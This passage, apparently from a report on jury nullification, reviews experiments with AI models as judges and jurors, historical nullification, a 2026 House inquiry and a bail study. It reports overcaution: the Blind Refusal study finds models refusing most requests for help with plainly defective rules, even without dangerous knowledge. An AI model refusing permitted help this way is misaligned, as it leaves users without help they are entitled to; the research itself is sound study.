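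The court could reduce the unfairness by having both the machine and a person decide each sampled case separately, then applying the more lenient result. Nobody would be worse off for being in the sample, although getting a second decision would still be a matter of luck. Comparing the two sets of decisions could also help people outside the sample. If human judges repeatedly spared parents who took medicine for their children and the machine repeatedly convicted them, the court could send every such case to a person.

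## Do AI judges and jurors depart from the law when its result is unjust?

Eric Posner, a Chicago law professor, and Shivam Saran have twice tested whether an AI system would spare the people whom human judges spare, by giving it a case that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Both times the system followed the law more closely than the judges did. Other researchers have used LLMs as jurors, or asked them to help people get around unjust rules.

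A full test of nullification would need a defendant who is guilty under the law, a law that makes the conviction unjust, and a model that has been told it may acquit. Each of these studies meets only some of these conditions.

### A war crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić was the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, which supported the Bosnian Serb army while it attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

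Spamann and Klöhn (2016) based an experiment on the case. Thirty-one US federal judges each acted as an appeal judge and had an hour to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction. They had the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. For some judges, the earlier decision was that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and for the others, that it was essential, which favoured reversal.

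The researchers also varied the defendant. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's behaviour after the war was legally relevant to whether he had aided the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

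Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of that judgment and the earlier decision. It read the agreed facts and the briefs in full. It decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

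| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent favours conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent favours reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most when the precedent was against Horvat. GPT-4o upheld his conviction all 25 times, while six in ten judges voted to overturn it. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students, and that the judges behaved as legal realism predicts. Legal realism is the view that judges are also influenced by fairness, policy, sympathy or ideology, and that this shapes the law in practice.

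The figures do not fully fit that conclusion. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, and the students followed that precedent more often. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. A model with that tendency would sometimes depart from the law to the defendant's disadvantage, which is the opposite of nullification.

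Even more strangely, the judges ruled for Horvat much more often when the law was against him than when it was on his side. Sympathy made a large difference when the precedent favoured conviction and almost none when it favoured reversal. Only about eight judges decided each version. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o ignored sympathy than that judges bend the law out of sympathy.

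Sympathy for a defendant is also different from believing that the law is unjust. Horvat's remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but few people would call a law against aiding war crimes unjust, or think that regret makes a conviction under it wrong. The experiment tests whether anything besides the law influences the decision. Someone who nullifies has to be open to such influences, but a model could ignore a defendant's charm and still object to a cruel law.

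GPT-4o was also less consistent than its formalism might suggest. Posner and Saran allowed it some randomness but used numbered seeds so that they could repeat each run. When they later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, 24 decisions changed.

### Attempts to change GPT-4o's mind

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one attempt, they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but set it aside, writing in one opinion that his efforts "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". It upheld convictions more often than it had without the instruction. It also stopped following the precedent, although it still cited precedent in 89 per cent of its opinions. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

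Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story by Lon Fuller in which trapped cavers kill and eat a companion to survive, and five judges disagree about whether they are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would overturn Horvat's conviction, two would uphold it and one would be unable to decide, so it could describe a judge who departs from the law. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. In the role of a legal realist, it explained why the precedent was good policy.

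GPT-4o also failed when asked to predict the judges' decisions. It estimated that 18 of 25 judges would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so it completely missed their reaction to Horvat. This suggests that a system meant to show mercy by predicting what people would do might not work well.

The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's responses when it was prompted to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's ruling. Posner and Saran present this as the only prompt that made it more like a human judge. Yet they report that it was more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges had been more likely to convict the unsympathetic one.

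The researchers also asked the model to decide a case unethically. It objected at length, then agreed to play an "unethical judge" and surrounded its opinion with disclaimers. Because the prompt asked for misconduct, the response is little evidence of whether the model would depart from the law out of mercy. A model might similarly resist an instruction to acquit against the law if it treats every departure from the law as misconduct.

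Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times, using GPT-4o at other settings and six other models, which helps test whether the first result arose only because GPT-4o was an early and rigid model. Twelve of the repeats came out closer to the students than to the judges. Sympathy had no consistent effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings tested, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so at one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting, and sympathy had no effect on the newer Gemini 3 Pro at either.

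Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it was reading summaries. This seems inconsistent with their description of the materials. Those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

The second test in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute than a war crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann had already given the same dispute to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

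Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard requires courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. They placed the accident in one state and the friends' homes in the other, then swapped the two. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

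GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, decided each of the eight versions 25 times and followed the law in all 200 decisions. The judges followed it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or, this time, on the judges. The second experiment supports the finding that AI systems are formalists, but it doesn't confirm that judges favour sympathetic people.

The cap seems to have mattered more to the judges. The law required the cap in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. They avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran think some judges were trying to do justice, because the cap would have cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. GPT-5 applied the cap every time the law required it.

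This case comes closer to a lawful but unjust result than Horvat's appeal does. It is clearest when a Wyoming judge hears about an accident in Kansas, because the rule then plainly requires the cap. By the paper's figures, all the judges applied the cap when Rodgers was the more sympathetic friend, but only a third did when Parker was. Each group had only a handful of judges, so the difference could be chance. Overriding the cap also takes money from Rodgers, who would have to pay about half of the full award himself.

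In 2019, after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to have a jury set damages. Courts in other states have struck down similar caps. A model that applied every valid cap would have given those courts no sign that anyone found the caps unfair.

The judges probably defied the law less often than the 52 per cent figure suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has a single right answer, so a judge applying it who chose the state of the accident may have been using lawful discretion. Other judges may have misread where Parker lived.

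Seven other models took the same test.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it applied the law of the friends' home state wherever the case was heard, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. Its error was a legal mistake unrelated to mercy. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, however, tended to avoid the cap, much as the judges did. Posner and Saran suggest, as one possible reading, that some AI judges will depart from the law only when it is vague enough to hide the departure. The two strongest models never departed from the law, even when GPT-5 had instructions to consider sympathy directly.

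These results suggest that models become stricter as they improve, but two experiments cannot establish a trend, and companies have released newer models since. Posner and Saran suspect that models are strict because legal texts influence them and because developers train them to respect the rule of law. A developer could loosen that training.

### Whether formalism makes a worse judge

Posner described both experiments in a public lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The war crimes paper makes the same argument at greater length, concluding that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than professionals are because it decides like a student and students would make worse judges.

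Posner has not shown that following precedent was the students' weakness. Students could be worse judges because they lack experience of witnesses, lawyers and sentencing, and still be right about Horvat. He would need evidence that the professionals' departures from precedent led to better results.

He also gave three reasons to doubt that AI will replace judges. The first is Tasioulas's worry that a system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The second is that judges belong to a system of higher and lower courts that responds to political and social pressure, and a machine would be hard to fit into it. The third is a paradox about the official account of judging, since real judges sometimes decide for one reason and publish another. A machine that copied them perfectly would have to hide its reasons too, and Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

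When a case could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Cases with no clear answer

GPT-5's perfect score came from a dispute that the experimenters had designed to have a right answer, so it doesn't show how models decide cases that divide judges. Suttle and Lillis used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four LLMs wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model versions acted as judge.

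Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would have won half the time if the quality of the advocate made no difference. The better advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and 90 per cent of the time. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real appeal narrowed the gap only slightly.

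Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two arguments. The winner changed in at least 11 per cent of trials for every judge, and in 58 per cent for the least stable one. Some models that had seemed hard to persuade were poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so their decisions were closer to random.

A model can apply clear law rigidly but rule erratically when the law is unclear. A defendant whose only defense is that the law is unjust can benefit from this inconsistency only if her lawyer makes the law look uncertain. Her acquittal would then depend more on the lawyer's skill, and perhaps on who argued first, than on the injustice of convicting her.

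### AI jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault that the accuser reported years later. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the same eight-page transcript that human participants had read in 2023. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the length of the delay in reporting. The models gave 2,304 responses.

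On average the models put the probability of guilt at about 64 per cent, higher than the human average of 59. But they returned guilty verdicts in only 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for people. The models often acquitted a man they thought was probably guilty. The law requires this, because a 64 per cent chance of guilt falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The human participants, rather than the models, seem to have departed from the law here, by convicting too readily.

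The models also varied much less than people did, but they were not neutral. The odds of a guilty verdict were 58 per cent higher for a white defendant than for a Black one, a bias the human participants shared. The odds were also 18 times higher with five accusers than with one.

Wu tested how 20 models acting as jurors reacted to a defendant's statement. In each of the 500 invented cases, the defendant had some plausible defence, such as self-defence. The models decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or justified what had happened. The verdict stayed the same roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the time. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average after reading the statement, and the other five became more lenient. Wu notes that human jurors can also take an emotional plea as a sign of guilt.

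Wu gave each AI juror an invented background and political outlook, which strongly affected their verdicts. Jurors were more lenient to defendants who resembled them and harsher to those who did not. If a court used such jurors, whoever wrote their biographies could strongly influence the verdict. Even the lenient verdicts were not nullification, because the instructions told jurors to acquit if they could not uphold a guilty decision or if the evidence did not support the charge. They did not mention acquitting someone whose guilt was clear.

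*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) reports difficulty in getting models to behave like jurors at all. Some models refused to rate evidence as a juror would, on the grounds that this would be legal advice. One invented a 102-year-old juror who worked part-time as a DJ and part-time as a marine biologist. Another gave as its juror Michael Scott, the main character of the television comedy *The Office*, which is the source of the article's title.

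Harrington and Stillwell then asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10, and had three models answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. GPT-4.1 was off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. Guessing the average human rating each time would have been closer, with an error of 2.03. Claude tended to underrate the evidence and Gemini to overrate it. An open model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better.

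No participant in that study gave a verdict, so it cannot show whether a model would nullify. It does suggest that an off-the-shelf model is a poor guide to what real jurors would do, much as GPT-4o was for real judges.

### The North Carolina mock trial

The mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, in which three chatbots acquitted the defendant, is the closest of these tests to an actual jury trial. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, adapted it from a case in which he had defended a teenager. He set it in 2036, under an imaginary law that allowed AI juries, and presided as judge. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and staff transcribed what they said for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

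The defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. The victim, a white 15-year-old, testified that Justus stood behind him with a menacing stare while another student demanded money. The victim said he might have run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he had never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about the robbery.

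Standing near a robbery is not a crime. According to ChatGPT's final analysis, the prosecution had to prove that Justus shared the robber's intent, or had assisted or encouraged the robbery. The chatbots acquitted Justus because of doubt that the prosecution had proved any of this, so the verdict applied the law and was not nullification.

According to UNC School of Law, the judge in the real case convicted quickly and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. The chatbots' verdict still wasn't nullification, because they reached it by applying the burden of proof. Two honest jurors can reach different verdicts on the same testimony, as Vaughan recognised in Bushell's case, and an appeal court usually decides whether the evidence could support a conviction. The chatbots may therefore have protected Justus better than the real judge protected Kennedy's client while still following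 the law.

Eisha Jain doubted that the chatbots could see nullification as an option, and she also noticed that they argued like lawyers. She would expect human jurors to recall how they had behaved at 15. A juror who did that might decide that a confused moment between teenagers did not belong in a criminal court, even if Justus had meant to frighten the other boy.

Another panellist, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, was unsure whether the chatbots understood the standard of proof. They had called themselves undecided while giving confidence scores of around 0.55. Kotzen pointed out that someone who is 55 per cent sure of guilt is not undecided in a criminal trial, because the verdict must be not guilty.

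The organisers could have tested for nullification by adding one fact to the trial, such as a message in which Justus agreed to block the victim's escape. If the chatbots had then convicted him, that would have shown that their first acquittal depended on doubt. They would have nullified if they had acquitted him again while admitting that the prosecution had proved its case.

### Models that recognise an unjust rule and still refuse

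*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports an experiment mainly about unjust rules, but it tested chatbots as assistants, not as judges. Each of its 1,290 invented users asks for help getting around a rule. One is a journalist who wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. Most of the rules are defective in one of four ways: an illegitimate authority imposed the rule, its content is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The rest are sound rules, included for comparison.

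The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem at once. They sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven developers and used GPT-5.4 to sort the replies. The models declined to help with 75.4 per cent of the requests about defective rules. Some of those requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also declined 59.6 per cent of those that did not call for such knowledge.

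The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defective rules and 4.2 per cent of those about sound ones. In 57.5 per cent of the replies about defective rules, the model also considered whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers thought that GPT-5.4 overcounted these replies, so the true figure is probably lower. In many replies, the models discussed what was wrong with a rule but still declined to help anyone break it.

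The models differed widely in how often they helped with requests about defective rules. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with at most 10.8 per cent and Grok 4 with 58 per cent. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules, so much of its help was indiscriminate. Pattison and colleagues rate the Claude and Gemini models best, though no model both helped often with requests about defective rules and firmly refused to help evade sound ones.

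Models were least helpful, at 22.7 per cent, when the rule was valid and properly applied but the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Equity exists for such cases, and a mother who takes insulin for her son is asking a court for the same kind of exception.

The same models would not necessarily convict her. An assistant that declines to help leaves the user's situation unchanged, but a juror has no neutral option, because refusing to acquit means convicting or preventing a verdict. An assistant also hears only one side and cannot check the story, so a cautious refusal guards against the possibility that, for example, a journalist who wants to evade censorship is really a fraudster. By the end of a trial, a juror has heard evidence from both sides, and the defendant may have admitted the facts. Most importantly, the law gives a juror the power to acquit, whereas nobody has authorised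 a chatbot to exempt people from a landlord's rules.

The study shows that a model can recognise an injustice without acting on it. GPT-4o similarly acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but upheld his conviction. Asking a model whether a law is unjust would therefore not be enough to predict its verdicts.

### An experiment that would test nullification

None of the judge experiments, the juror studies, the mock trial or *Blind Refusal* combines a plainly guilty defendant, a clearly unjust law and a model with permission to acquit.

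An experiment could test how a model responds to an unjust law by inventing one. The fugitive slave laws would be a poor choice, because every model has been trained on texts that condemn them and might simply repeat that judgment. Suppose an imaginary country makes it a crime to shelter workers who flee forced labour in its mines. A farmer admits that she hid one of them in her barn. The model acts as the juror, and the farmer is clearly guilty under the law.

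The experimenters would vary the instructions. In the first group of runs, they would tell the model to decide the case but would not mention nullification, just as American judges do not mention it to human juries. In the second, they would tell the model that it must convict if the prosecution has proved the crime. In the third, they would tell it that it may acquit a guilty person if a conviction would be seriously unjust. Judges Leventhal and Bazelon disagreed about how such permission would affect human jurors, but neither had any data. Comparing the first and third groups would provide data on how it affects models.

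The farmer's case would need at least two others for comparison. In one, she hides a violent robber who has escaped from prison. If a model acquits her in this case too, it is merely lenient, as Grok 4 was with requests to evade sound rules. In the other, several villagers beat a runaway worker, and the model is told that their neighbours approve. A model that acquits the villagers is following local opinion, as the jury did in the Till case.

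The verdicts alone would not show why a model acquitted the farmer. It might invent a doubt about whether she knew who was in her barn, although she has admitted that she did. The experimenters would have to separate those acquittals from ones in which the model accepts her guilt but calls the conviction unjust, then change the facts to test the stated reason. They would also need human jurors to decide the same cases, so that they could tell whether a model that acquitted the farmer in 40 of 100 runs was more or less lenient than a jury.

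If models acquitted her only when they had permission, whoever writes the instructions would in practice hold the power to nullify. If they convicted her even with permission, as GPT-4o kept convicting Horvat, developers would have to change how they train the models to make nullification possible.

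## Do human departures from the law correct injustice or add error?

The case for keeping people in court who can acquit against the law, or for letting machines do the same, depends partly on how people have used that power. Juries have used it for centuries without giving reasons, so researchers have to guess at their motives. Judges usually leave some written record, and researchers can now compare thousands of their decisions.

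### How often juries nullify

The standard estimate of how often juries and judges disagree comes from the 1950s, when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago collected questionnaires from American judges about 3,576 criminal jury trials. The judges recorded how they would have decided each case and, when the jury disagreed, why they thought it had. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel reported that in 19 per cent of trials the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in about 3 per cent it convicted someone the judge would have acquitted.

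Most of those acquittals were probably not nullification. The judges attributed 21 per cent of them, or about 4 per cent of all trials, to the jury's values alone, such as dislike of a law or pity for the defendant. They attributed another 45 per cent to a mixture of values and doubts about the evidence. Including those would raise the figure to about one trial in eight. Kalven and Zeisel thought that doubtful evidence frees jurors to follow their sympathies, because they can acquit without feeling that they are defying the law. Jurors who do this may not know whether they are nullifying.

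Because juries deliberate in secret, these figures rest on the judges' guesses. A judge who found the evidence strong might attribute an acquittal to sentiment even if the jurors had disbelieved a police officer. Asking the jurors would not settle the matter, since they swore to follow the law and so have a reason to say they did.

In the 1990s some American courts reported that juries failed to agree on a verdict in nearly 20 per cent of trials. The average had been about 5 per cent, and some observers suspected nullification. Paula Hannaford-Agor and Valerie Hans looked for it in a 2003 article, using National Center for State Courts data from more than 370 felony trials in four courts. Jurors had answered questions about the strength of the evidence and the fairness of the law. Doubts about the evidence explained the hung juries better than objections to the law did, though such objections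 seem to have played some part. A lone juror who refuses to convict also protects the defendant less than an acquittal would, because the government can usually retry the case.

Few defendants are tried by a jury. In the federal courts, only about 2 per cent go to trial. If juries nullified in 4 per cent of those trials, fewer than one defendant in 1,000 would benefit directly. More may benefit indirectly, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges they expect juries to reject.

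### Fugitive slaves, Prohibition and the Jim Crow South

In 1851, a crowd in Syracuse, New York, broke into a jail and freed a man whom officers had arrested as a fugitive slave. A grand jury indicted 24 people. The first four trials produced three acquittals and one conviction, and the government then gave up prosecuting the other 20 defendants.

Other famous acquittals from the period are weaker examples of jury nullification. After a slaveholder died in a fight with fugitives and their supporters at Christiana, Pennsylvania, prosecutors tried Castner Hanway for treason. The jury acquitted him within minutes, but the judge had told the jurors that the facts did not amount to treason, so they were following the law.

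These verdicts helped the rescuers more than the people they rescued. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a federal commissioner decided without a jury whether to return someone to slavery, and he earned ten dollars if he ordered the return and five if he refused.

Juries also resisted Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that lasted from 1920 to 1933. By one rough estimate, they refused to convict in as many as 60 per cent of alcohol cases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that these refusals helped the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the ban, pass quickly. They may have, but by 1933 the government also badly wanted the tax revenue. The fugitive slave acquittals had no such quick effect.

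Formalists point out that legislators cannot tell why a single jury acquitted. But when juries across the country refuse to enforce the same law, bad witnesses can hardly be the whole explanation.

Southern juries used the same power to protect men who killed Black people. An all-white, all-male jury took about an hour to acquit the two defendants in the Emmett Till case. A few months later both men described the killing in a paid magazine interview, and the bar on retrial protected them. The defence had suggested that the body might not be Till's, which gave the jurors an excuse to acquit within the law.

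Even a one-way override can do serious harm, because an unjust acquittal leaves a victim's family without justice and gives other attackers reason to think they will go unpunished.

Defenders of nullification blame racist acquittals on the selection of jurors rather than the power itself. Clay Conrad, an American lawyer and author of a history of nullification, points out that the communities that supplied racist juries had also elected racist police, prosecutors and judges. Officials seldom prosecuted racist killings and made little effort when they did. This is a fair account of Mississippi in 1955, where a conviction would have been unlikely even if jurors had sincerely sworn to follow the law.

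Jury selection matters partly because verdicts have to be unanimous. A jury drawn from the whole of the county where Emmett Till's killers were tried would have included Black jurors, and the killers could not have been acquitted without their votes. A mixed jury would not guarantee a just verdict, but it would make it much harder for one group to excuse crimes against another. The record therefore supports giving the power to override the law to a mixed group more than to a single official or a uniform jury. Nobody knows how many just and unjust acquittals nullification has produced, so we can't tell whether it has done more good than harm overall.

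### The 2026 inquiry in Washington

On 13 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into two Washington groups that train potential jurors. Free DC campaigns for the city's self-government, and Harriet's Wildest Dreams wants to abolish prisons. The committee asked activists for documents about the training, according to *House GOP investigates DC jury nullification trainings by leftists* (Crozier and Deese, 2026). Comer accused the groups of "blatantly facilitating the violation of the constitutional right to an impartial jury".

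In April, Republican Representative Julia Letlow of Louisiana had already introduced the *No Rogue Jurors Act* (2026), which would deny federal money to any organisation that promotes jury nullification. The House referred the bill to Comer's committee.

The most detailed account of a session is *Inside the leftist network working to sabotage Trump’s DC prosecutions* (2026), from the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper. Its reporters observed a session in August with about nine attendees. Qiana Johnson, a co-founder of Harriet's Wildest Dreams, advised them to cover political tattoos and be as neutral as Switzerland during jury selection. Organisers said that nobody should lie and that sworn jurors should not attend. But one volunteer suggested that she could deny belonging to an abolitionist organisation because she had never paid dues or received a card.

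Another group, Freedom Trainers, gives a reason for such caution in its training slides, warning that people who announce a plan to nullify will probably be removed before the trial begins, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The advice is sound about how courts behave, but it also extends the silence that the Second Circuit protects in the jury room to jury selection, where the law protects it less. Josh Blackman, a constitutional law professor, told the Examiner that attending a workshop would not disqualify a juror, but that deliberately withholding information the judge needs could break the law.

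The groups and their supporters describe the inquiry as retaliation. Rich (2026), in *MAGA-led House Oversight Committee targets D.C. community organizations*, a report in the left-wing People's World, notes that Free DC had been fighting Comer's bill to restrict the city's power to tax. Fulton (2026), in *House Oversight Chair Is Using His Power to Investigate DC Organizers*, adds that the delivery company DoorDash withdrew its support for the bill on 1 October after Free DC urged customers to delete their accounts. The investigation began 12 days later. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and the conduct Comer complains of could still be wrong. Even Turley, a critic of the campaigns, accepts that such investigations raise legitimate concerns about free speech.

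Both sides may be exaggerating what the training achieves. Johnson claimed 40 to 50 per cent of the credit for the acquittal of Sean Dunn, who threw a sandwich at a federal agent in 2025. The Examiner reports monthly sessions of nine to 50 people. If 50 came every month, the sessions would reach 600 people a year in a city with roughly half a million potential jurors. If jurors were chosen at random, about one jury in 70 would include somebody trained that year. That person could block a verdict alone, but would have to persuade the other 11 jurors to acquit.

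It is also unclear whether Dunn's jurors nullified. A grand jury, which decides whether a serious charge may go to trial, had refused to indict him for a felony, and prosecutors then charged him with misdemeanour assault. Lynch reports in *Flummoxed Republicans investigate why DC juries don’t trust Trump* that the agent testified he felt the sandwich through his ballistic vest. The trial jurors deliberated for about seven hours. They may have objected to the prosecution, or doubted that throwing a sandwich at an armoured officer met the legal definition of the offence.

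The same uncertainty applies to at least nine cases in which Washington grand juries refused to bring charges. Jeanine Pirro, the city's chief federal prosecutor, suspects that biased people have got onto juries. She told the Examiner that jurors had described colleagues who said little during selection and then refused to deliberate. But Paul Bryant and Edward Dana, whom federal grand juries declined to indict, were later found guilty of simple assault in the local court. That suggests the grand jurors may have rejected the more serious charge, or the evidence for it, rather than opposed any punishment for these men.

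Judge Leventhal expected jurors to save nullification for cases they felt strongly about. An organised campaign could weaken that restraint by recruiting people who want to nullify before they know what the case is. A machine that flagged suspicious acquittals could not solve this problem, because it would have no more information about the jurors' motives than Pirro has.

### Bail decisions in Harris County

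Judges' motives are easier to study, at least where judges decide many similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, a magistrate can grant a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, or set a secured bond, which normally requires payment before release. The study used 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and focused on 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the cases.

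The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Several trees often predict a magistrate's decisions about equally well, so the researchers gathered all the good ones instead of using only the best one. They set aside any decision that every good tree got wrong. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions.

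Most magistrates therefore behaved as if they followed a formula, but the formula differed between them. The defendant's age helped predict the decisions of all 21. For 12 of them, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 facts most useful for predicting their decisions, which is a reason to look for bias but doesn't prove it. The decision trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

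The researchers measured consistency by matching decisions with similar ones by the same magistrate and by a colleague. The same magistrate reached the same result about 76 per cent of the time, while a colleague did so about 55 per cent of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

Because magistrates refuse to release most defendants, they would agree more often by chance than two coin tosses would. Two magistrates who each released a random 17.5 per cent of defendants would agree about 71 per cent of the time. Agreement as low as 55 per cent suggests that some magistrates are much more lenient than others or react in opposite ways to the same facts, unless the matched cases were more evenly split between release and refusal than the full set.

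The 21-point gap between the two figures is more informative. Facts missing from the records, such as how badly a victim was hurt, should reduce both figures by about the same amount, so the gap probably comes from the magistrates themselves, if they heard similar kinds of cases. The 76 per cent figure may be too high, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that did not fit each magistrate's pattern.

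This strongly supports the complaint in *Noise* that a defendant's fate depends on who hears the case, but it is a weaker argument for abolishing overrides. Much of the inconsistency came from magistrates who each applied their own rule fairly steadily, and a shared guideline for ordinary cases could reduce it. The county could adopt one and still let magistrates depart from it in unusual cases.

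### The decisions that no formula predicted

The best place to look for such departures is among the decisions that the researchers set aside as "unexplainable". These made up about 18 per cent of the total, or roughly 4,000 decisions, and the share ranged from 2 to 33 per cent depending on the magistrate. In principle, they could have come from bias, corruption or whim. The researchers read the files for 100 of them and traced each to one of three causes.

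| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An error in the data | Someone ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond on one form |
| Charges or custody outside the county | A defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere |
| Details that the database left out | Two men faced the same charge of family assault, but one had been far more violent |

In the last example, one man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first on a personal bond but not the second. A risk score based only on the charge and the men's criminal records might have been the same for both.

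Manchanda and colleagues describe all three causes as noise, because each makes a magistrate harder to model. The differences between them matter to someone deciding whether to keep an override. A wrongly ticked box isn't evidence about the magistrate's judgment, though it shows why a person should be able to correct the record. In the cases of the man in custody elsewhere and the two assaults, a magistrate knew something relevant that the data lacked. The researchers do not argue for replacing judges, and they give this need for recourse as a reason to keep people involved.

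If the researchers drew their sample of 100 at random, as many as 3 per cent of the unexplainable decisions, or about 120 cases, could still have been arbitrary. More importantly, the explanations came largely from the magistrates' own notes. The federal judges who favoured a sympathetic war crimes defendant never mentioned sympathy in their reasons, and a magistrate who liked a defendant could likewise have written down a more respectable reason for releasing him.

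The study also cannot show whether the departures were wise, because it has no data on what defendants did after release. Research on New York City bail decisions, which Manchanda and colleagues cite, did use such data, and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. That is a serious criticism of judges' average performance, but it doesn't establish that they were wrong in the particular cases where they had information the algorithm lacked.

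Texas law left the choice of bond to these magistrates, so none of them was refusing to apply the law. The county's earlier bail system comes closer to producing a lawful but unjust result. Until 2019, a fixed schedule set how much people charged with misdemeanours had to pay for release, and magistrates had little discretion in practice. Many poor defendants stayed in jail because they could not pay. The rule was consistent, and replacing it took several years of civil rights litigation. Under the settlement, which two of the researchers help to monitor, most people charged with misdemeanours are now released automatically, and magistrates hold hearings only in the more serious cases.

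Formalists can fairly say that the new rule freed far more people than occasional mercy would have. But people sat in jail while the lawsuit continued, and nobody in the courtroom had the authority to spare them. A county that automated its old schedule would have had the same problem and might have processed defendants faster.

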